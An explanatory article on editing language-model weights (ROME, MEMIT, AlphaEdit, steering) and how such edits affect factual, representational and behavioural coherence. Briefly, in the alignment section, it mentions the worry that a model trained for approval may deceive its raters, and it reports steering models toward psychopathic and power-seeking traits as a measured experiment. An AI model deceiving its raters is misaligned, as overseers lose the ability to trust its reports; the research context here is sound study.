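# Aligning a model by editing its weights, and what this does to its internal coherence

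## Editing weights, fine-tuning, and what coherence means

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Developers who want a finished model to behave differently usually train it further on examples. They can also work out which weights to change, and by how much, and write the new values directly into the model. Researchers mostly call this model editing, though it is also known informally as "neurosurgery" or "model surgery".

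A stock example of model editing changes the location a model gives for the Eiffel Tower. An ordinary model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an essay for AI safety researchers, describes an edit that changes the answer to "Rome". It is easy to check the new answer, but harder to tell whether the model would now direct a tourist to an Italian airport or still describe the tower as overlooking the Seine. Coherence is the fit among a model's beliefs, its internal representations and its behaviour. Neither editing the weights directly nor fine-tuning guarantees it, so the two methods are worth comparing.

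### One prompt in one transformer block

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining computation as a stream. At each position in the prompt, every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the program turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" should have one of the highest.

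A layer, or transformer block, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can carry information about "Eiffel Tower". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, or neuron, of that longer vector. A second matrix, the down-projection, returns the result to the original length. Fact edits usually target the MLP layer because many editing methods assume that it works rather like a lookup table, taking in a vector that stands for the Eiffel Tower and returning one that raises the probability of "Paris".

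The entries of these matrices are called weights, or parameters, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors the network computes while processing a prompt, and they vary with the prompt. A representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a place or the falsehood of a sentence.

To find out what a pattern stands for, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Li and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads gave results no better than random guessing (50%), but the best reached 83.3%. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, so activations can contain information about truth that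 doesn't reach the output.

### Three ways to change behaviour

To fine-tune a model on data, a developer collects examples and continues training on them. Gradient descent sets the new weights by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that reduces the error on those examples. In a weight edit, someone chooses which weights to change and computes the change using a formula, a measurement of the network's internals, or arithmetic on weights.

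Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a common way to compute this vector. The researcher averages the activations at some layer over each of two sets of prompts that differ in the trait of interest, then subtracts one average from the other.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as a landscape and its activations as a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, while steering deflects the path. A weight edit also reshapes the landscape, so in this picture it belongs with fine-tuning.

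Editing and fine-tuning differ in what determines the change. A developer who fine-tunes can freeze part of the network, but the training examples determine how the remaining weights change, and they may teach the model things that nobody intended. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) points out that with editing, weight arithmetic and steering, a researcher decides which behaviour to change, which layers to intervene on and how strongly.

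The boundary between weight editing and fine-tuning is a little blurry. Popular methods for rewriting facts, such as ROME, use gradient descent, but only to find an activation vector that would make the model produce the new answer. Because they then use a formula to calculate the new MLP weights from that vector, they still count as weight editing.

### Changing a matrix along one direction

Many edits take the form of a low-rank update, a change to a weight matrix that acts along only a few directions. The smallest kind, a rank-one update, uses a single pair of vectors:

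W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v. For any input x, the new output is W′x = Wx + u(v·x), where the dot product v·x measures how far x points along v. The edit therefore adds a multiple of u to the output of any input for which v·x is not zero, and leaves other outputs unchanged.

If a matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and u = (2, −1) and v = (1, −1), then uvᵀ has rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1). Adding uvᵀ to W gives the edited matrix W′, with rows (3, 0) and (2, 2).

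| Input x | v·x | Output before, Wx | Output after, W′x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | none |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (2, 3.5) | (3, 3) | (1, −0.5) |

All four numbers in the matrix have changed, but the input (1, 1) still gives exactly the same output. "Low-rank" describes how few directions a change acts along, and a low-rank edit may well alter every weight in the matrix. The edit is still compact, since u and v together hold only 8,192 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has almost 16.8 million weights.

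The problem is in the bottom row of the table, where the input (1, 0.5) receives half the change because it overlaps with v, even though it was not the target. Similarly, if the activations for the Louvre overlap with those for the Eiffel Tower, editing the tower's location will also shift the outputs for the Louvre.

A rank-one change to W can come from fine-tuning as well as from editing. LoRA, a widely used kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product the developer adds to W. With the rank set to one, that product has exactly the form uvᵀ. This is still fine-tuning, because gradient descent on examples determines u and v.

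Weight arithmetic is closer to the border between weight editing and fine-tuning. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the basic method, which is to subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then add the difference to a model to give it a capability or subtract it to remove one. The last step is arithmetic, so the result is a weight edit. But the difference comes from training, so it may also carry anything the model learned by accident from the training examples.

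### When steering is an edit to the bias

The matrix multiplications in a transformer can all take the form h′ = Wh + b. The vector b is the bias, a set of weights that the layer adds whatever the input. (Some models leave it out, which amounts to setting it to zero.) Suppose a developer steers such a layer by adding a vector s to its output, with strength m. The output becomes

Wh + b + ms = Wh + (b + ms).

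The right-hand side is the output of an unsteered layer whose bias is b + ms. If the steering applies at every token position, the steered model and the model with the edited bias compute the same thing on every prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a special case of changing parameters.

Li and colleagues had already implemented the same intervention as both activation steering and a weight edit. Their method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with true answers. A fixed matrix carries each head's output into the residual stream, so the shifts in one layer add up to a constant vector. The team wrote that vector into the layer's bias and published an edited version of LLaMA-2 7B that needs no steering code.

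The equivalence between steering and adding a bias has limits. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vector only at the last token of the prompt, which an ordinary bias cannot do because it acts on every token. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) considers a bias inside a block, ahead of the nonlinear function. The function distorts what the bias adds before it reaches the residual stream, so the bias is no longer equivalent to steering. In practice, an operator can also turn steering off or halve it between conversations, but undoing an edit requires a copy of the old weights or a record of the change.

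A rank-one update W′ = W + uvᵀ gives W′h = Wh + u(v·h), so u also behaves like a steering vector, with a strength that depends on the input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) makes this point about the down-projection. Each column there is the vector that one neuron contributes when it is active, so adding u to a column produces a steering vector that the neuron's activation switches on. Erasing a direction is also a rank-one update. To stop a matrix W from writing along a unit vector r, an editor replaces W with W − r(rᵀW), which is W + uvᵀ with u = −r and vᵀ = rᵀW.

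If the distinction between steering and editing is partly a matter of implementation, the two should produce similar results. Xu and colleagues tested this on two mid-sized open models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using full changes to a layer's weights, LoRA and steering vectors. They varied the strength of each intervention and measured how far the model leaned towards a target trait and how well it did its task. All three methods produced similar curves. The lean grew roughly linearly with strength and then levelled off, while task performance was best near zero strength and fell on both sides.

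How the researchers obtained the vector mattered far more. On a multiple-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%. A steering vector computed as a simple difference of averages raised the score to 53%, while a vector of the same size fitted to examples by gradient descent raised it to 97%. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about power-seeking, where the first vector raised the score from 1.87 to 2.95 out of 4 and the second raised it to 3.30. Two models and one untrained method are thin evidence for a general rule, but the comparison supports drawing the main distinction by what determines a change. Some methods here are also hybrids. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains one additive vector per layer and freezes everything else, which is fine-tuning in the form of steering.

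### Why alignment researchers want direct edits

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Direct edits appeal to researchers because they need little data and computing power and promise a change that can be located in the network. Li and colleagues used about 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to raise LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. Fine-tuning all the weights on an equally small sample reached 47.1%. However, putting worked examples in the prompt reached 49.5%, so the intervention had no advantage over this simpler method, and it disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than fine-tuning did. Li and colleagues also worried that a model trained for human approval may learn to please its raters by deceiving them. Editing an internal direction for truth might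 avoid this. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also seeks changes that can be located. It instructs an AI editor to find the neurons, heads or directions responsible for a failure and to justify each change with evidence. The most ambitious proposal is to find an AI's goal inside the network and rewrite it.

All of this assumes that a behaviour is located in a small part of the weights. *Scalpel and Brush* states this assumption outright, but it may be false. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* cites work by Hase and colleagues in which the success of a fact edit did not correlate with whether the edit was made where the model stored the fact. An edit can apparently work even where the fact isn't stored, so its success is poor evidence that the editor understood the network.

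### What people call the practice

"Model editing" is the established term, but writers use it for more than weight edits. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* includes methods that leave the weights intact and send certain questions to a second model, methods that train a helper network to produce the update, and one that fine-tunes a model to imitate a copy of itself with the new fact in its prompt. The term also applies outside language models. Synced's *MIT Open-Sources a Toolkit for Editing Classifiers* (2021) covers an early case from image recognition, in which MIT researchers used a single picture of a car to rewrite one layer of a network so that it would treat a wooden wheel like an ordinary one.

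The surgical terms are less precisely defined. Barmina and colleagues say they use "brain surgery" metaphorically. Their "tensor surgery" includes tasks such as renaming layers or storing weights at lower precision, which need not change a model's behaviour. "Neurosurgery" has no authoritative definition.

The newest name is "weight-space programming", which Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT introduced in November 2026. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes the experiment that drew the most attention, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the loops to a direction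 that two MLP layers wrote into the residual stream, and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same approach raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which seldom looped, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit seems to have removed an obstacle to an ability Qwen already had. The paper cautions that an editor may find such a change by trial and error, without understanding the network.

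### Three kinds of coherence

Belief coherence is agreement between what a model says about a claim and what it says about the claim's logical and probable consequences. People often lack it, as when someone tells others that a friend has moved from Paris to Rome and then posts the friend's birthday card to Paris. An edited model fails in the same way if it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but recommends the Paris Métro for getting there. Being in Rome would also make it much more likely, though not certain, that the tower's ticket office staff speak Italian, and a coherent model's answers should reflect that.

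Representational coherence is the preservation of the geometric relations among a model's internal representations of related things. Editing a model can distort these relations, just as stretching a paper map to correct one town's position distorts the distances between its neighbours. In a network, these distances are between activation vectors, so researchers have to measure them inside the model. A model may still answer familiar questions correctly while the damage shows up only in these measurements.

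Behavioural consistency means that a model shows the same trait or belief across different wordings and tasks, and in both its stated reasoning and its final answer. An edit against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can fall short in each of these ways. For example, the edited model might correct a false claim when a user asks about it neutrally but endorse it when the user claims to be an expert. Or it might reach the right conclusion in its written reasoning and still agree with the user in its final answer.

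Fluency is separate from coherence. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, on the left bank of the Seine" is a fluent sentence, but its claims are inconsistent because the Seine doesn't run through Rome. Xu and colleagues measure something close to fluency, which they call utility. It covers whether the output is readable, on topic and in the requested format. Their example of a failed restaurant review begins "food food wonderful ???". A model that writes like this is too broken for its beliefs to be worth testing, but passing the utility test shows only that a model can still write a review, not that its beliefs are coherent.

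Benchmark scores also don't show whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another. The jump in Qwen's mathematics score, which came with far fewer endless loops, is not evidence either way. Scores need careful interpretation even as measures of ability. *Scalpel and Brush* compares its edits with random edits of the same size, and checks separately whether a model solves more problems or only writes its answers differently.

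The usual test of a good edit is in some tension with coherence. Researchers who edit facts count an edit as successful only if it changes the target and leaves everything else intact, and they use control questions to check for collateral damage. But an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the model's answer about the nearest river. If every other changed answer counts as damage, the best score goes to an edit that leaves the tower in Rome beside the Seine. The control questions have to come from facts that the new claim doesn't affect, and when a claim has many probable consequences, it is not obvious which facts those are.

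Unedited models are not perfectly coherent either. Before any editing, LLaMA-7B already had that 40-point gap between what a probe could recover and what the model answered. An incoherent answer after an edit is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence against the edit. The useful comparison is between the original model, the edited model, and a model fine-tuned to make the same change, all given the same tests.

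## Rewriting stored facts with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The best-known weight edits change individual facts stored in a model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022, writes one fact into one layer. MEMIT, from later that year, writes thousands of facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2024, restricts the change to the weights so that it should disturb other facts less. All three rely on the same account of how a transformer recalls a fact, and that account came from an experiment called causal tracing.

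### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They mainly tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They ran it three times on each prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the first run, they left the model undisturbed and recorded every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which hid the subject and made "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they added the same noise but restored the vector from the first run at one token position in one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector must have carried information the model needed.

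Across 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Vectors just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the strong effect at the end of the subject's name was a new finding.

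A vector in the residual stream is the sum of what earlier components have written, so this result doesn't show which component wrote the useful part. When the team restored only MLP outputs at the last subject token, they recovered 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. In both cases they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's MLP output made almost no difference, so even the original evidence doesn't place a fact in one layer.

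Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector representing the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. Attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. This describes the average case, and individual facts can differ. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the subject's last token, "Electric", hardly mattered.

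### Keys and values

ROME edits the down-projection, the second matrix of an MLP layer. Researchers who work on editing call the input to this matrix a key and its output a value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) One matrix can store many key-value pairs, at least approximately.

To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME needs a key k∗ and a new value v∗. It computes the key by running the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower", and averaging the inputs to the down-projection at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the text before the name.

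Before changing any weights, ROME uses gradient descent to find the value, an output vector that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

### Deriving the ROME update

Let W be the original down-projection and W′ the edited one. Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already stores, and the columns of V the matching values. The square matrix C = KKᵀ measures how strongly the entries of the keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

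The derivation assumes that training left W as the best possible fit to the existing pairs, in the sense of the smallest total squared error between WK and V. A standard result about least squares then gives

WC = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix W′ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it has to satisfy W′k∗ = v∗ exactly. Minimising an error subject to an exact condition calls for a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector Λ, and the equation becomes

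W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying on the right by its inverse gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

Only Λ is still unknown. Multiplying both sides by k∗ and setting the result equal to v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗), so the full update is

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The edit is a rank-one update to W. The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The vector C⁻¹k∗ determines which other inputs the edit affects, and by how much. The denominator scales the change so that the edited layer maps k∗ exactly to v∗.

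As a two-dimensional example of the formula, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1), and let C have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then C⁻¹k∗ is (4/3, −2/3) and the denominator is 4/3, so the row vector is (1, −0.5). The gap v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1). Multiplying the gap, written as a column, by the row vector gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Adding this matrix to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

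W′ sends the edited key, (1, 0), to its intended new value, (0, 1). But suppose the key for the Louvre is (0, 1). The original matrix sent that key to (0, 1), and W′ sends it to (0.5, 0.5), so the edit to the Eiffel Tower has also changed the value stored for the Louvre.

The edit leaks to the Louvre even though the two keys are at right angles. If the formula left out C, the output for the Louvre would not change. The off-diagonal entries of C show that existing keys tend to point along (1, 1), and ROME's update shifts the output for a key in that direction only half as far as the update without C would. The formula minimises the total disturbance over a large sample of keys, which may mean disturbing a particular fact more.

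### How ROME compared with fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they built for the test. An edit succeeds if the edited model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The same test on rephrased prompts measures generalisation. To measure specificity, they asked the model about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. They ran 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL, restoring the original model before each one, and compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning on the single new statement.

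| Method | False answer preferred | Same, on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning on one sentence with no limit on the weight changes made the model give the new answer for subjects it didn't apply to. With a limit, the model mostly learned the exact sentence it was trained on. ROME largely avoided both problems. But training on one sentence is a weak form of fine-tuning, and these results don't carry over to training on a large and varied set of documents.

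The generated text shows the same difference. The team edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After ROME, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, and it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. After the restricted fine-tuning, the model wrote in one completion that Curie developed vaccines and in another that he discovered radium. Fifteen volunteers compared text from the two methods and were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

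ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing both takes two edits, whereas a person who learned that the Space Needle had moved would change both answers.

### Whether the edit has to go where the fact is

Meng and colleagues (2022) tested causal tracing by applying ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best in the middle layers (peaking at layer 18), roughly the region where tracing had found the strongest effects. The researchers took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

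*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023), which the alignment essay cites, challenges this inference. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing located each fact, the layer it picked out for a given fact should also be the best one to edit for that fact, but Hase and colleagues found no such relationship.

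A defender of ROME could reply that, in the original paper, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own layer. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so later layers receive only the sum, and it makes little difference which layer contributed what. If so, averaged tracing can identify the right range of layers even though tracing a single fact doesn't identify the best layer within that range.

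If that answer is right, ROME can still change a model's outputs, but a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored.

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of how edits distort internal representations, traced facts through its own two-layer model and edited the first MLP layer because it scored higher. *LOKI* (2026), however, notes that in some architectures the best layers to edit are in the middle or later part of the network, and suggests that always editing the same layers limits current methods.

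### Writing many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write a large batch together. For one layer, the change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and each column of R is the difference between a target value and the current one. C₀, which plays the role of C, is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of existing keys, multiplied by a number λ that the editor chooses, typically 15,000.

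ROME maps the new key exactly to its value, while MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on new and old facts. A larger λ protects old facts better but makes the edits weaker. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ set equal to C, MEMIT moves the output for the key (1, 0) four-sevenths of the way to its target. It also moves the output for the Louvre four-sevenths as far as ROME does.

MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, because several small changes should do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that layer 8 should produce for each fact, then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current output and that vector. Changing one layer alters the inputs to every later one, so MEMIT runs the model again before changing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It repeats this for each layer until the change to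 layer 8 closes the rest.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tested MEMIT by inserting 10,000 correct facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. Before editing, the model answered 26.4% of the questions correctly. After editing, it answered 96.7% correctly, and 89.7% when the questions were rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached only 21.0% on the edited facts and cut accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%.

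Ordinary fine-tuning did much better than ROME here, scoring 69.6% on the edited facts and 24.1% on unrelated ones. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning applied its objective once to all the facts, while ROME made 10,000 separate changes. An error in ROME's published code, which other researchers found two years later, may also have contributed to its failure.

### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

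MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that preserve the old facts. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys whose outputs should stay the same, in practice the keys for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. If a change Δ to the weights W satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so each key gives the same output as before.

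To find such a change, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions in the space of keys. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how much the kept keys extend in that direction. AlphaEdit then multiplies the update by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction in which the kept keys extend. In a long series of edits, it also penalises changes to the outputs for facts it has already edited.

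Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the editor wants to keep only the Louvre's key, (0, 1). Then P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the edit requires, and it leaves (0, 1) where it was. (This ignores a term in the published formula that penalises large updates. With that term, the edited key would get only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), although the effect shrinks as keys get longer.)

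This guarantee is harder to meet when there are many facts to protect. Suppose the editor wants to preserve all the sampled keys that went into C. The eigenvalues of C are 1.5, in the direction (1, 1), and 0.5, in the direction (1, −1). Neither is zero, so no direction is free and AlphaEdit could not make any edit. In practice, the method treats directions with eigenvalues below a cut-off as free, and Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01. In the example, a cut-off of 1 would free the direction (1, −1), and the last row of this table gives the result.

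| Edit | Edited key (1, 0), target (0, 1) | Louvre's key (0, 1) | Typical key (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| AlphaEdit, keeping (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| AlphaEdit, keeping (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

With the cut-off, AlphaEdit fully protects (1, 1) but moves the Louvre's output twice as far as ROME did. No edit could protect both keys, because (1, 0) is the difference between them, so keeping both their outputs unchanged would keep its output unchanged too. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but the Wikipedia sample alone contains 100,000 keys.

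*BetaEdit* (2026) found this problem in a real model. In practice K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so AlphaEdit's free directions are only approximately free. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the outputs for keys that AlphaEdit was meant to protect drifted further with each edit, often by more than they did under MEMIT. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection also weakens an edit whose key lies mostly in the protected directions. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds that the free directions may run out as edits accumulate.

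AlphaEdit was nevertheless a large improvement on some models. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the CounterFact edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. On GPT-J the gain was small, because MEMIT already reached 98.6%. Even on Llama 3, the share of similar subjects that kept their correct answers fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the guarantee for the sampled keys did not extend to all the neighbours of an edited fact.

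### Disabling edits and gradual forgetting

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to make many edits in a row to GPT-J, with facts from the CounterFact dataset. The model's answers about subjects similar to the edited ones got steadily worse, and then its performance collapsed. The collapses coincided with sudden jumps in the distance between the edited weights and the originals. The gradual decline lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

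With ROME, editing a single fact could cause the collapse, and researchers called these disabling edits. The model might repeat one word endlessly. It lost earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks, and further editing no longer worked.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced disabling edits to a mistake in ROME's published code. The formula uses the key k∗ in several places. The code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some of them and the key for the prompt without a prefix in others. The denominator (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous.

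Gupta and colleagues corrected the code to use the averaged key throughout and called the result r-ROME. They then made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one after another. After the last edit, the model preferred the new answer in 62.4% of cases with the original code and 97.9% with r-ROME, which also stopped the sudden collapses.

Correcting the programming error in ROME stopped the collapse but not the slow decline. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same 5,000 edits separately, each to a fresh copy of the model, 80.6% of similar subjects kept the right answer. When they applied all the edits to one model with r-ROME, their corrected version, the figure was 59.5%. Some of the damage to neighbouring facts therefore comes from repeated editing itself, which they regard as a limitation of ROME that their correction doesn't address.

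### Thousands of edits in sequence

More recent work has tested 10,000 or more edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added CounterFact edits one at a time to Llama 3 8B Instruct. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the edits stopped working after about 2,000, and the model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell sharply. But the same model remained usable after 10,000 edits made in a single batch.

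The difference lies in how the changes add up. Liu and colleagues derived worst-case limits on the overall size of the edited matrix. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if each edit takes account of them, as in AlphaEdit. If all the edits are made in a single batch, the limit doesn't rise at all. The proofs assume that the keys and gaps stay within bounds, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse, but the methods ranked in the same order in the experiments. In one variant of MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy dropped.

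Liu and colleagues then rewrote the update so that adding facts one by one gives the same matrix as adding them all at once. Their version keeps a running sum of kkᵀ for the edited keys and measures each new fact's gap against the original weights instead of the latest ones. The match is exact when the edited layers are independent, but may not be for methods such as MEMIT, in which changing one layer affects the inputs to the next.

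After 10,000 single edits with this method, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the CounterFact edits, but for only 49.0% of rephrased prompts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. It kept its original output on just 8.8% of unrelated prompts, down from 11.3% after 1,000 edits. The table has no row for the unedited model, so it isn't clear how much of that low score was due to editing. These results suggest that collapse is avoidable, but a model that avoids it may still give the new answer to one wording of a prompt and not to another.

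Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently tested AlphaEdit in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and found a similar limit. They reproduced the original results for 2,000 edits almost exactly, but performance held only up to 3,000 edits and broke down at around 5,000. On Llama 3 8B, the share of edits for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one fell from 99.3% at 2,000 edits to 49.0% at 5,000. AlphaEdit lasted longer than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Suresh and Hariharan added facts in batches of 100, so 2,000 facts took 20 updates instead of 2,000.

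The edits damaged more than the model's factual knowledge. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score (measured as F1, from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B was stable on this test up to about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply, even though none of the edits concerned refusals.

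Results varied widely between models. GPT-J's edit success fell to 48.3% at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain the recovery, which may be an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on two other small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches the stream unaltered. Phi-3 combines matrices that other models keep separate, which may have misdirected the edit.

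Editing can damage reasoning even when the method looks stable. *Moir* (2026) tested AlphaEdit with different samples of text for estimating which keys to protect. The choice made little difference on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. On Qwen3, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks) fell almost to zero when the sample came from Wikipedia, but stayed near their original levels with the paper's alternative sample. Wikipedia contains little arithmetic or code, so the sample may have missed the keys those tasks depend on. Changing the sample means recomputing the statistics used to choose the protected keys, which *LOKI* estimates takes about 56 hours for Llama 3 8B on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

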